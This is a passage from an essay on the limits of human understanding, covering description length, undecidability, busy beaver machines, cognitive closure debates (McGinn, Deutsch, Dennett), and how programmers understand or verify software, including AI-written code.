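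Counting shows that descriptions of the necessary size exist, but not that they contain ideas a larger mind could reason with. A system might take 10¹⁸ bits to write out and have a shortest description of 10¹⁶ bits, which is 25 times the 50 terabytes. On Wilkenfeld's account, a mind that could hold and use this description would understand the system. But someone could make such a system by tossing a coin 10¹⁶ times and writing out the results 100 times, and people can understand everything about that system except the tosses.

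Yudkowsky returned to this in *Complex Novelty* and argued that some insights require a brain of sufficient size and design. He was willing to bet that no chimpanzee could grasp the ideas behind solving a Rubik's Cube, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. This example makes it plausible that larger minds have ideas that smaller ones lack, but it is weaker evidence about memory, because chimpanzee brains differ from ours in design as well as size.

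### Systems that come apart

Corbin argued that people can still understand a large description by taking it in pieces, as long as its ideas are chunkable. All they need, he wrote, is "a lot of paper, patience, time, energy, and motivation". Yudkowsky objected that, even among systems that have regularities, only a tiny subset have parts small enough for a person to understand.

A simplified example shows roughly how small the subset could be. In a system of 1,000 parts, each of the 499,500 pairs of parts may or may not interact, so there are 2⁴⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns of interaction. Suppose that people can understand the system only if it divides into 100 groups of ten, with parts interacting only inside their own group and groups interacting only as wholes. Each group contains 45 pairs of parts, and there are 4,950 pairs of groups, so each way of dividing up the parts allows 2⁹⁴⁵⁰ patterns.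 There are fewer than 2⁸⁵³⁰ ways to divide them, so people could understand fewer than 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or less than one in 2⁴⁸¹⁰⁰⁰ of those possible.

This count treats every pattern as equally likely, but the systems we meet are not a random sample. Herbert Simon explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches with 1,000 parts, and both often stop to answer the telephone. Whenever Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus has to place about 2.3 million parts on average to finish one watch, and Hora about 1,170. Simon concluded that complex systems are far more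 likely to evolve if they have stable parts.

He called many such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within the parts are much stronger than interactions between them. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between cubicles, the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days. To predict how one room will warm or cool, we need the average temperature of the other rooms but not the temperature of every cubicle.

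Simon's argument is a good reason not to apply a count over all possible programs to programs that someone designed or that evolved. Programmers divide software into parts partly so that they can understand it. But the argument does not imply that the parts will be small enough for people to understand. If Hora used units of 100 parts instead of ten, a watch would take about 1,740 placements, which is still very few. If only 1 in 100,000 placements were interrupted, Tempus would need about 1,005 and would gain nothing by using units.

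Training a neural network adjusts all its weights together, and nothing in the procedure requires the result to divide into pieces that people can follow. Researchers have to examine networks to find out whether it does. Simon thought that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our observation and understanding, so we may see the structure as often as we do partly because systems that have it are easier to study.

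### Gases and combination locks

The proof sketch covers descriptions that reproduce a pattern exactly, but understanding rarely requires exact reproduction. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. No one could hold all their positions and speeds in mind, but anyone can learn that squeezing the air into half the space at the same temperature doubles its pressure. This fits Sandberg's view that understanding is relative to a level of detail. He added that predictions need only be right with high probability.

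Even coin tosses are predictable at a coarse level. In a million tosses, the number of heads will be within 1,500 of 500,000 more than 99% of the time. People can therefore understand some incompressible systems well enough for many purposes.

Coarse descriptions work when the details average out, as they do for the pressure of a gas, but fail when a single detail matters. For example, a combination lock with 20 digits stays shut for all but one of 10²⁰ combinations, so "it stays shut" is an extremely accurate summary of its behaviour but doesn't identify the combination that opens it.

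### Proving that no short description exists

Applying Yudkowsky's argument to a particular program requires showing that the program has no short description. The length of the best description found so far is poor evidence of that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

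Anthropic used Claude to cut a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. At ten seconds a line, the original would take more than eight years of waking hours to read, and the shorter version about two weeks. The mathematician James Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, as IBTimes Australia reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But anyone who judged how much there was to understand by the original's length would have overestimated it by a factor of at least 200.

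In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any set of axioms that proves only true statements has a limit, L. No specific object can be proved from those axioms to have a Kolmogorov complexity greater than L.

The proof uses a program that goes through every possible proof from the axioms until it finds one that some object has a complexity greater than L, and then prints that object. Suppose this program takes 10,000 bits, plus the bits needed to write down L. If L is 20,000, that adds 15 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would print an object that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. This is impossible, so no such proof exists.

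For ordinary mathematics, L is probably small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by researchers who study small Turing machines, describes a 215-state machine that goes through every proof in standard set theory. Its rule table contains about 4,200 bits. Chaitin's program would have to do slightly more, but in a compact enough language L should still be in the thousands of bits. The lowest estimate of human memory, Landauer's, was a billion bits. Standard set theory therefore almost certainly cannot prove that any particular program is too large to describe within human memory.

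Chaitin's theorem does not rule out being confident without a proof. If we know that a 100-terabyte file records coin tosses, we can be practically certain that no description of it fits in a brain. We have no such assurance about a program produced by design, evolution or training. In 2002, Sandberg similarly suspected that we cannot easily predict which objects we will be able to understand.

### Short programs

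Kolmogorov complexity is not a good measure of how hard programs are to understand, because short programs can be hard. The halting problem shows this. It is the task of finding one method that determines, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

Suppose a program H could always predict correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program C that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text. C runs forever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts otherwise. When C receives its own text, it halts exactly when H predicts that it will not. So H gets at least one case wrong, and no such program exists.

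Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs compute. Suppose a method could tell whether any given program squares its input. For any program P, we can write another program that first runs P, then reads a number and prints its square. The new program squares its input exactly when P halts, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. By Rice's theorem, no method can test every program for a property that depends only on the program's output for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

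Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program, so they leave open what people can prove about one program at a time. A few sentences were enough to prove that the card-sorting program always halts. The theorems also apply to every computer, however large, so they give no reason to think that a superintelligence would be free of these limits.

A larger mind might still settle more cases. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky noted that a program that can solve the halting problem for all machines up to some size must be about that large. But this only sets an upper limit on what a program of a given size can solve. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 states could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50. Adding random bits to a program makes it larger and more complex, but no better at mathematics.

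### Busy beavers

The busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how soon the difficulty appears. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Knowing BB(n) would let you determine whether any such machine halts, because one still running after BB(n) steps will never stop. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, since it could then be used to solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

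BB(1) to BB(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The proof, which a computer checked, determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, 2025).

The machine that holds the record has a short explanation. According to Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Pascal Michel showed in 1993 that its rules amount to a simple calculation. The calculation starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine halts. The values of x are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. These 15 numbers summarize 47 million steps. Even so, nobody seems to have a better reason for the machine's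 long run than luck, since a typical starting number leads to a remainder of 2 after about three tries.

According to Brubaker, the most notable machines with five or six states all have fairly simple descriptions like this, although some researchers had expected tangled rules with no pattern. No one designed these machines to be understandable, so they are some evidence against judging by a count of all possible programs. But researchers can describe only the machines they have managed to analyse, and many have not been analysed.

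In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini model to look for such descriptions for 1,094 six-state machines that nobody had proved to halt or run forever. Their system simulated each machine, looked for repeating blocks on its tape, guessed rules for how the blocks change, and tried to prove those rules. It found 50 candidates and proved rules for 25 of them, including 11 that nobody had analyzed before.

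### Antihydra

An exact description of a program may still leave the most important question about it open. Antihydra is a six-state machine whose rule table contains about 58 bits, fewer than it takes to specify a position of a Rubik's Cube. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives an equivalent program that starts with x = 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, the program adds 2 to the counter if x is even or subtracts 1 if x is odd, then multiplies x by 1.5 and rounds down. It halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

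| Round | x | Odd or even | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |
| 7 | 90 | even | 11 |
| 8 | 135 | odd | 10 |

Odd and even values seem to turn up equally often, so the counter moves as if a coin toss decided whether it goes up by 2 or down by 1. Researchers have followed it for 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion, after which the counter stood above 137 billion. If the values really were random, the chance of the counter ever falling to −1 would be less than 1 in a number with 28 billion digits. Nobody has proved that Antihydra runs forever, because nobody can show that the values will keep behaving as if they were random.

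Nobody can determine BB(6) until someone settles whether Antihydra halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 essentially different unsolved machines at the end of October 2026. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below it, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

An explanation can be much shorter than a program's run or much longer than its code. The sorting program has a short explanation even though it can make billions of swaps. Antihydra is tiny, but a proof that it never halts may need mathematics that nobody has invented. No computable formula gives a maximum length, based on a program's length, for proofs that a program never halts. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by searching all proofs up to that length. So for some programs that never halt,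 the shortest proof is too long for any brain to hold, even if the program is much smaller.

This is a better argument for the tape-length conclusion than Yudkowsky's, because it is about the size of the explanation and applies even to small programs. Universalists can still reply that people might find a way to divide such a proof into parts they can understand.

### Where the axioms run out

For some machines, more memory would not help, because the usual axioms of mathematics do not settle whether they halt. The 215-state machine in the estimate of Chaitin's L is one of them. It halts only if it finds a proof in standard set theory that 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

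*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented a 7,910-state machine whose behavior set theory cannot determine. Stefan O'Rear reduced the number of states to 748 the same year, and Andrew Wade had reached 432 by August 2025. The record fell four times in October 2026, partly through the use of ChatGPT and Claude, to 215 states. A 192-state machine followed in November (theHigherGeometer, 2026), but it tests the consistency of New Foundations, a different set theory.

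People can understand the 215-state machine very well. They can explain its purpose in a sentence, and most mathematicians would confidently predict that it never halts, because they believe set theory is consistent. They, like any other mind, would need stronger axioms to prove that it never halts.

With n bits of memory, questions about halting become decidable in principle, but answering them may take 2ⁿ steps. For only 400 bits, that is more than the 10¹²⁰ operations Lloyd estimated for the observable universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a similar change for proofs. No program can tell for every statement whether it has a proof, but a program can tell whether it has a proof of at most n bits by trying all 2ⁿ possibilities. Gödel asked in a 1956 letter whether there was a much faster method. This question became the P versus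 NP problem, and Aaronson writes that nearly all specialists assume the answer is no.

A memory limit can also replace a question with an easier one. On a tape with a trillion squares, Antihydra would run out of room after about 63 rounds, because x grows by half each round and the machine stores x as a row of x 1s. We can therefore work out exactly what Antihydra would do on a computer with that much tape, but this does not tell us whether it would ever halt with unlimited tape.

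## Whether some ideas are beyond human concepts

Anyone who has followed Antihydra for eight rounds knows what it would mean for the program to halt, but they lack a proof either way. Some philosophers think people also face another kind of limit, because some truths may involve ideas that human minds cannot form, however much memory and time they have.

A lamp with eight switches shows the difference. Flipping any switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, and the lamp is off when all the switches are down. The switches have 256 possible settings, so someone could list the result for each. People who know about odd and even numbers don't need the list, because the lamp is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. Someone who could not form that idea, or an equivalent one, could manage with the list. But if an electrician added a ninth switch, this person would have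 to try all 256 new settings, and more paper would not help them predict the results.

The tape-length argument concerns programs that take up too much room, or whose explanations do. The person who cannot form the idea of an odd number has a different kind of limit, which more memory would not remove. Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, called this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. If human minds are closed to some theories, even a small program could be beyond human understanding.

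### Deutsch's dilemma

David Deutsch thinks human minds have no such gaps. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he replied to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argued that if our brains are only too slow or short of memory, we can use computers, as people have long used pencil and paper. If we instead lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world cannot be explained, a claim he called "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He concluded that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained.

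Deutsch gives the usual reply about memory, that people can store more in notebooks. A common objection is that extra storage doesn't increase how much a person can think about at once, which can determine what kinds of theories they can consider. Someone who knows the positions of only seven of the lamp's eight switches cannot tell whether the lamp is on. A person who could compare the lamp with only seven switches at a time might therefore find no pattern, although the pattern is very simple. This limit need not be permanent, because someone with a larger memory could find the rule and explain it in one sentence, but some ideas may have no such short explanation.

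Deutsch went further in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if someone built a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. But this, like Smigrodzki's hopes for rebuilt brains, does not address an argument about people as they are now.

The charge of supernaturalism is harder to defend. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. A computer program tries to learn when the lamp is on. It gives each switch a score, adds the scores of the switches that are up, and predicts "on" if the total is above a threshold. After each mistake, it can adjust the scores and the threshold. With both switches down, the total is 0 and the lamp is off, so the threshold cannot be below 0. Either switch alone turns the lamp on, so each score must be above the threshold. But then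 the sum of the two scores is also above it, and the program wrongly predicts "on" when both switches are up.

More memory would only let this program store its scores to more decimal places. The computer it runs on could run a better program, but this program cannot turn itself into that one. Its limit comes from an ordinary fact about its design. McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, similarly insisted that the mysteries he described were natural, not supernatural, and that what a mind finds intelligible depends on its endowment.

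Deutsch could reply that he was objecting to arbitrariness more than to magic. Anyone can invent a realm that only superhumans can explain, and nobody can check it, so he compared such a realm to the myth of Persephone. When Patel asked why no interesting problem could be insoluble in principle, Deutsch admitted that he had no proof, but argued that anyone who claims a limit must explain why it exists, as mathematicians have done for undecidable propositions. The demand is reasonable, but it leaves the universality of human minds as a conjecture. The dilemma does not prove it either, because a universal computer can run a program that is far from universal.

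### Driving licences and Mandarin

Patel asked whether everyone could explain what the cleverest people can. He said that 21 to 24% of Americans were in the lowest group of a national literacy survey, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He suggested that the theory of universal explainers fails if these people could never have invented quantum computing.

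Deutsch accepted that some people have brain damage that prevents them from doing such things. But he thought that a problem affecting 24% of the population must lie in software, by which he meant what people have learned and how they think. He knows someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He said that people who cannot read a driving licence are in a similar position, though they may have to learn much more of a culture than just its language.

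Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. Patel found it odd that parents could reliably detect a trait that researchers had missed.

The survey doesn't refute Deutsch, because it measures what adults can do now, not what they could learn. Twin studies have the same limitation, and people could inherit differences in speed yet all be able to learn the same things eventually. But Deutsch's answer makes his theory hard to test, because almost no failure to learn would count against it if he can blame software or lack of motivation. Learning a second language also shows only that people can learn another language of a kind that humans invented.

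### Problems and mysteries

Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, by Erhan Demircioglu (2016), quotes a passage in which Chomsky argued that the properties that let people learn human languages also prevent them from learning other possible languages. He thinks our ability to do science also has a fixed scope.

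Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) explain in *The end of science?* that Fodor thought every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The argument would apply to aliens and AI systems as well as people. But a fixed structure does not always restrict what a system can represent. For instance, Minsky's seven-state universal machine can run any program if it has enough tape. Fodor therefore needs a further reason to think that minds cannot build new concepts as freely as universal machines run new programs.

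Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may have properties we can never grasp. If the world exists independently of us, there is no guarantee that we can understand all of it. This argument allows for such properties but does not identify one.

McGinn's example was the natural property of the brain that explains how it produces consciousness. He thought that this property must exist but that people can never grasp it. He argued that we cannot find it by looking inward, which tells us about our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, or by looking at the brain, which shows us objects in space with no experience visible among them. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) describes his further claim that theories inferred from physical data will not help, because we never need to mention consciousness to explain such data.

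McGinn added an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. If we understood a general theory of how brains produce experiences, we could use it to work out from a bat's brain what its experiences are like. McGinn thought people cannot form a concept of those experiences. If he was right, we should be unable to understand the general theory either.

This is at least the kind of explanation that Deutsch asks for. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn assumed these facts about bats without arguing for them. McGinn had also written that a solution would need a new level of description, neither physical nor taken from experience. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists already had one, since they describe the mind as software. Many philosophers doubt that software explains consciousness, but McGinn's argument requires that there are no other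 sources of concepts, and it is hard to see how a list of the known sources could establish that.

### Whether a monkey can be baffled

McGinn suggested that people might be unable to understand consciousness, just as monkeys cannot understand electrons. Dennett pointed out that monkeys don't understand questions about electrons either, so electrons do not baffle them, whereas people have been asking about consciousness for centuries. He accepted that some things might be beyond human understanding, but wanted an example of a creature that understands a question and could never understand the answer.

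Dennett also used Chomsky's and Fodor's own views about language against them. Both hold that people can, in principle, understand infinitely many grammatical sentences. Dennett later argued that, among all possible books of fewer than 500 pages written in short English sentences, one must be the best account of consciousness, and he asked why we couldn't understand it. One reply is that the best book of that length may still be a bad one. Another is that people can follow every sentence and still not understand the whole, as with a long proof.

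Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer, but knows that "150 pounds" could be the answer and "yes" could not. According to Bevandić, Kriegel pointed out that trigonometry poses no problems for rats because they have no grasp of it. So Kriegel thought that if people understand the problem of consciousness, they must be able to understand what would solve it.

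This seems right for questions about weight but less convincing for questions that ask for an explanation. The program that gives scores to switches can answer yes or no when asked whether the lamp is on, but it cannot represent the rule that determines which answer is correct. It probably does not understand the question, so it is not quite the example Dennett wanted. Demircioglu points out that a person can ask "What is the property that physicists call 'space-time'?" with very little idea of what space-time is. People can ask about a property by its name or role without having a concept that would help explain it.

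In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn suggested that people may also lack the concepts to ask some questions. We would not notice these gaps, just as the monkey does not notice its ignorance of electrons. People's ability to ask about consciousness is therefore some reason for optimism about understanding it, but it is not evidence about questions that nobody has managed to ask.

### Counting the edges of a tesseract

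Some things seem beyond human concepts only because people can't picture them. Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but its corners and edges are easy to count. Joining each corner of a square to the matching corner of a second square makes a cube, and doing the same with two cubes makes a tesseract.

| Shape | Corners | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 4 |
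| Cube | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Tesseract | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 |

Someone who knows this rule can also work out that the five-dimensional version has 32 corners and 80 edges. They can predict and explain facts about a shape they cannot picture, which is much of what understanding requires.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argued that McGinn had overlooked this possibility. They distinguished having a true theory from grasping a theory intuitively, since people can do either without the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics gives extremely accurate predictions, yet physicists struggle to make intuitive sense of a particle that is in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry said that McGinn's evidence was mostly about how bewildering consciousness is, and that bewilderment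 does not mean scientists will never find the correct theory.

They conceded that this does not prove humans can understand everything. The distinction also helps universalists less than it may seem to, because someone can have a correct theory and know only how to put numbers into its equations. The tesseract is a good case for universalists because people can also explain why the rule works and how to extend it.

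Boudry and colleagues challenged believers in closure to demonstrate, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would bring us closer to a solution. This asks too much, since nobody can survey every tool that people might invent. Universalists would have just as much trouble proving that some combination will work for each problem. More usefully, Boudry and colleagues suggest in the same paper what a limit would be like. They expect that progress would require steadily more resources rather than stop suddenly. If so, it could be hard to tell from experience whether a subject was closed to us or only difficult.

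### What the chimpanzee comparison supports

Chimpanzees show that an intelligent animal can lack, without noticing, the ideas it would need to understand much of the world. The cause may be their software rather than their memory. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. He thought the ape's smaller memory would not matter much, because people use only part of their knowledge at any one time. If he is right, chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory because of their software. That is a limit of kind with a natural explanation, so it counts against his claim that such limits would be supernatural. He can still maintain that only humans have acquired software that can learn anything.

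Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, called the comparison with other animals "pseudo-biological" because it ignores language. Each person can use what other people have worked out, so a human brain has powers that no animal brain has on its own. Dennett thought this took humans off the scale that ranks animals. Language makes it risky to draw conclusions about people from chimpanzees, but it doesn't follow that nothing is beyond language. Demircioglu defends the comparison only as a reason to take closure seriously, like the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth.

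An example from computer science shows how little we can infer from one threshold about others. In it, a machine with a fixed set of states reads a row of symbols once. It can keep notes on a pile of cards, but it can only add a card to the top or take the top one off.

- With no pile, it cannot check that a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because a long enough row has more brackets than the machine has states to count with.
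- With one pile, it can add a card for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket. But no program lets it check that a row of As, a row of Bs and a row of Cs all have the same length. If it uses up its cards to compare the As with the Bs, it has none left for the Cs.
- With two piles, it can do anything a Turing machine can. One pile stores the tape to the left of the head and the other stores the tape to the right.
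- A third pile makes no further difference to what it can compute.

The single pile can grow without limit, so the one-pile machine is limited by how it can use its memory rather than by how much it has. Someone who knew only that one pile is better than none could not work out that a second would help and a third would not. Similarly, we know that humans can form ideas that chimpanzees cannot, but we can't tell from this whether other minds could form ideas that humans cannot. Universalists have a reason to expect that none could, since computing has a highest level and people can reach it with paper. However, that is a fact about carrying out programs, and nobody has shown that understanding has a highest level too.

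### Civilisation as a whole

Universality may be more plausible as a claim about human civilisation than about each person. Civilisation has launched rockets and sent messages around the world, which chimpanzees would never do at their current level of intelligence. It is hard to name anything comparable that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could. Perhaps a superintelligence would only do the same things faster and more efficiently.

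This claim needs a time limit. Without one, people could solve any problem with a recognisable solution by trying every possible text. The claim must also exclude help from AI systems as capable as people. If solutions found by its machines count as civilisation's own, then civilisation can, by definition, solve every problem that its machines can.

The lack of examples is some evidence for the claim, because people can often describe problems they cannot solve. But it is not strong evidence, since people who lacked the necessary concepts might not be able to describe the problem either. A superintelligence with a much larger working memory might also use ideas too big for any one person to learn.

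Dividing the work among many people would help with some of these ideas. Boudry and colleagues note that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. If an idea can't be divided into parts, however, adding more people may not produce anyone who grasps it. Civilisation might still get the same results without anyone grasping it. In Go, for example, sometimes no one can explain why one move is better than another except by saying that an AI program rates it higher.

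## What people understand of real software, and what they check instead

Thousands of programmers work on the Linux kernel, and probably none of them knows all of its 40 million lines. They can still change it successfully, because changing one part doesn't require understanding the whole. They also run checks that catch many mistakes in code they don't understand.

### How programmers read code

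Suppose a library's computer system contains this function, a piece of code that other parts of the program can use by name:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days <= 3:
        return 0
    return 50 * (days - 3)
```

A programmer reading it for the first time will probably guess from the name that it calculates the charge for an overdue book. The other lines fit this guess, since the 3 looks like a grace period in days and the 50 looks like a daily charge in pence. To check, the programmer can trace the code, which means working through it with a particular input. If `days` is 5, the condition in the second line is false, so the function returns 50 × 2 = 100.

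If the function were called `f` and its input `x`, a reader tracing it would get the same numbers but would not know that they were fees. The worker who did not know they were sorting cards was in the same position. Names can also mislead. If another part of the program passes hours to `late_fee` instead of days, each piece of code looks correct on its own. Experiments on whether naming conventions, comments and short functions help readers have had conflicting results, possibly because many of them used small snippets in artificial conditions.

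Programmers who use `late_fee` usually don't read it. They rely on its interface, a description of what it takes in (a number of days) and what it gives back (a charge in pence). If someone rewrote the function but kept the interface the same, the rest of the program would work as before. A person can therefore work on a program of any size if the part they are changing is small and the interfaces around it are accurate. But interfaces usually leave out details that occasionally matter, such as how long a function takes to run.

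Even so, programmers spend much of their day trying to understand code. Xia, Bao and colleagues studied professionals at work in *Measuring program comprehension* (2018). Most earlier studies were small or took place in controlled conditions, and they looked only at what people did in their code editors. Xia and colleagues sorted the programmers' activity into navigation, editing, comprehension and other tasks, and found that comprehension took about 58% of their time, often in web browsers and document editors. That figure includes any time they spent trying to understand code without succeeding.

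### Who understands the whole system

In a large system, different people understand different parts. The Linux kernel's source includes a file that lists who maintains each part, so anyone who wants to change one can find out whom to ask.

Dividing knowledge of a program among its maintainers works less well when a problem involves several parts. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The person who maintains the payment code knows that it repeats a request if it gets no reply within ten seconds. The person who maintains the database knows that it can take twelve seconds to reply at busy times. Each part works as its maintainer intended, but explaining the double charges requires what both people know. If one of them has left the company, somebody may have to spend days reading code to rediscover what that person knew.

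Mathematicians have begun to use Lean to divide up proofs in a similar way. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician in charge to a program manager who designs the project while people around the world fill in the missing proofs. These contributors need to know exactly what they have to prove, but not how the rest of the project will use it.

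In 2020, for example, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about its proof. Johan Commelin led a team that translated the proof into Lean and found only minor errors. According to de Moura, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

### What changes when AI writes the code

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a company filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, and nobody can read 45 times as much code in the same hours with the same care.

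In a survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they use AI, they are less likely to break a large problem into parts before writing code. They also reported less use of debuggers, which let them step through a program line by line. Both practices help people understand programs, so engineers who do less of them may understand less of their own software.

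In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learn when an AI helps them. They gave 52 people two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Without AI, everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

People who had used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had not averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin thought this was because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

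Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked only for code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
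| Asked questions at first, then only for code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Asked repeatedly for help with errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions may have been keener to learn. Still, having an AI write the code does not by itself prevent people from understanding it. The two people with the highest average let the assistant write their code, then asked about it until they understood it.

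In a later experiment, described in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate websites in less time, but did much worse (by more than 0.8 standard deviations) on 12 questions about their own code. Both groups then added features using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better code.

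Some questions were about how the website would change if a piece of its code changed. On Grimm's and Hills's accounts, such what-if questions are a good test of understanding. They were the only type on which the agent group did not do clearly worse. Agent users had more trouble remembering what was in their code and explaining what parts of it were for. The loss of understanding may therefore be smaller than the overall scores suggest, though the students could see the relevant code when they answered the what-if questions.

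Studies of how AI affects learning in general have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. The paper also cites an analysis of trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help lowered people's later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

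None of these tasks came close to the limits of human memory. The students could have understood every line of their websites, but with an agent they didn't need to. People often fail to understand software because understanding it takes time, and this can happen with programs much smaller than the largest a person could hold in memory.

### How a small checker can verify a long proof

People can check a program they don't understand by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they know. Someone who knows the library's rules can test `late_fee` with 3 and 5 days without reading the code. But tests cover only the inputs that people try. A function that takes a 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

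A proof can cover every input at once. For instance, two cases are enough to prove that `late_fee` never returns a negative number:

1. If `days` is 3 or less, the function returns 0.
2. If `days` is more than 3, then `days - 3` is positive, and 50 times a positive number is positive.

In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. One rule lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". A program can check a step just by comparing it with the rules, so the checker can be small even if the proof is enormous. The checker follows its instructions mechanically, like the man in the Chinese room.

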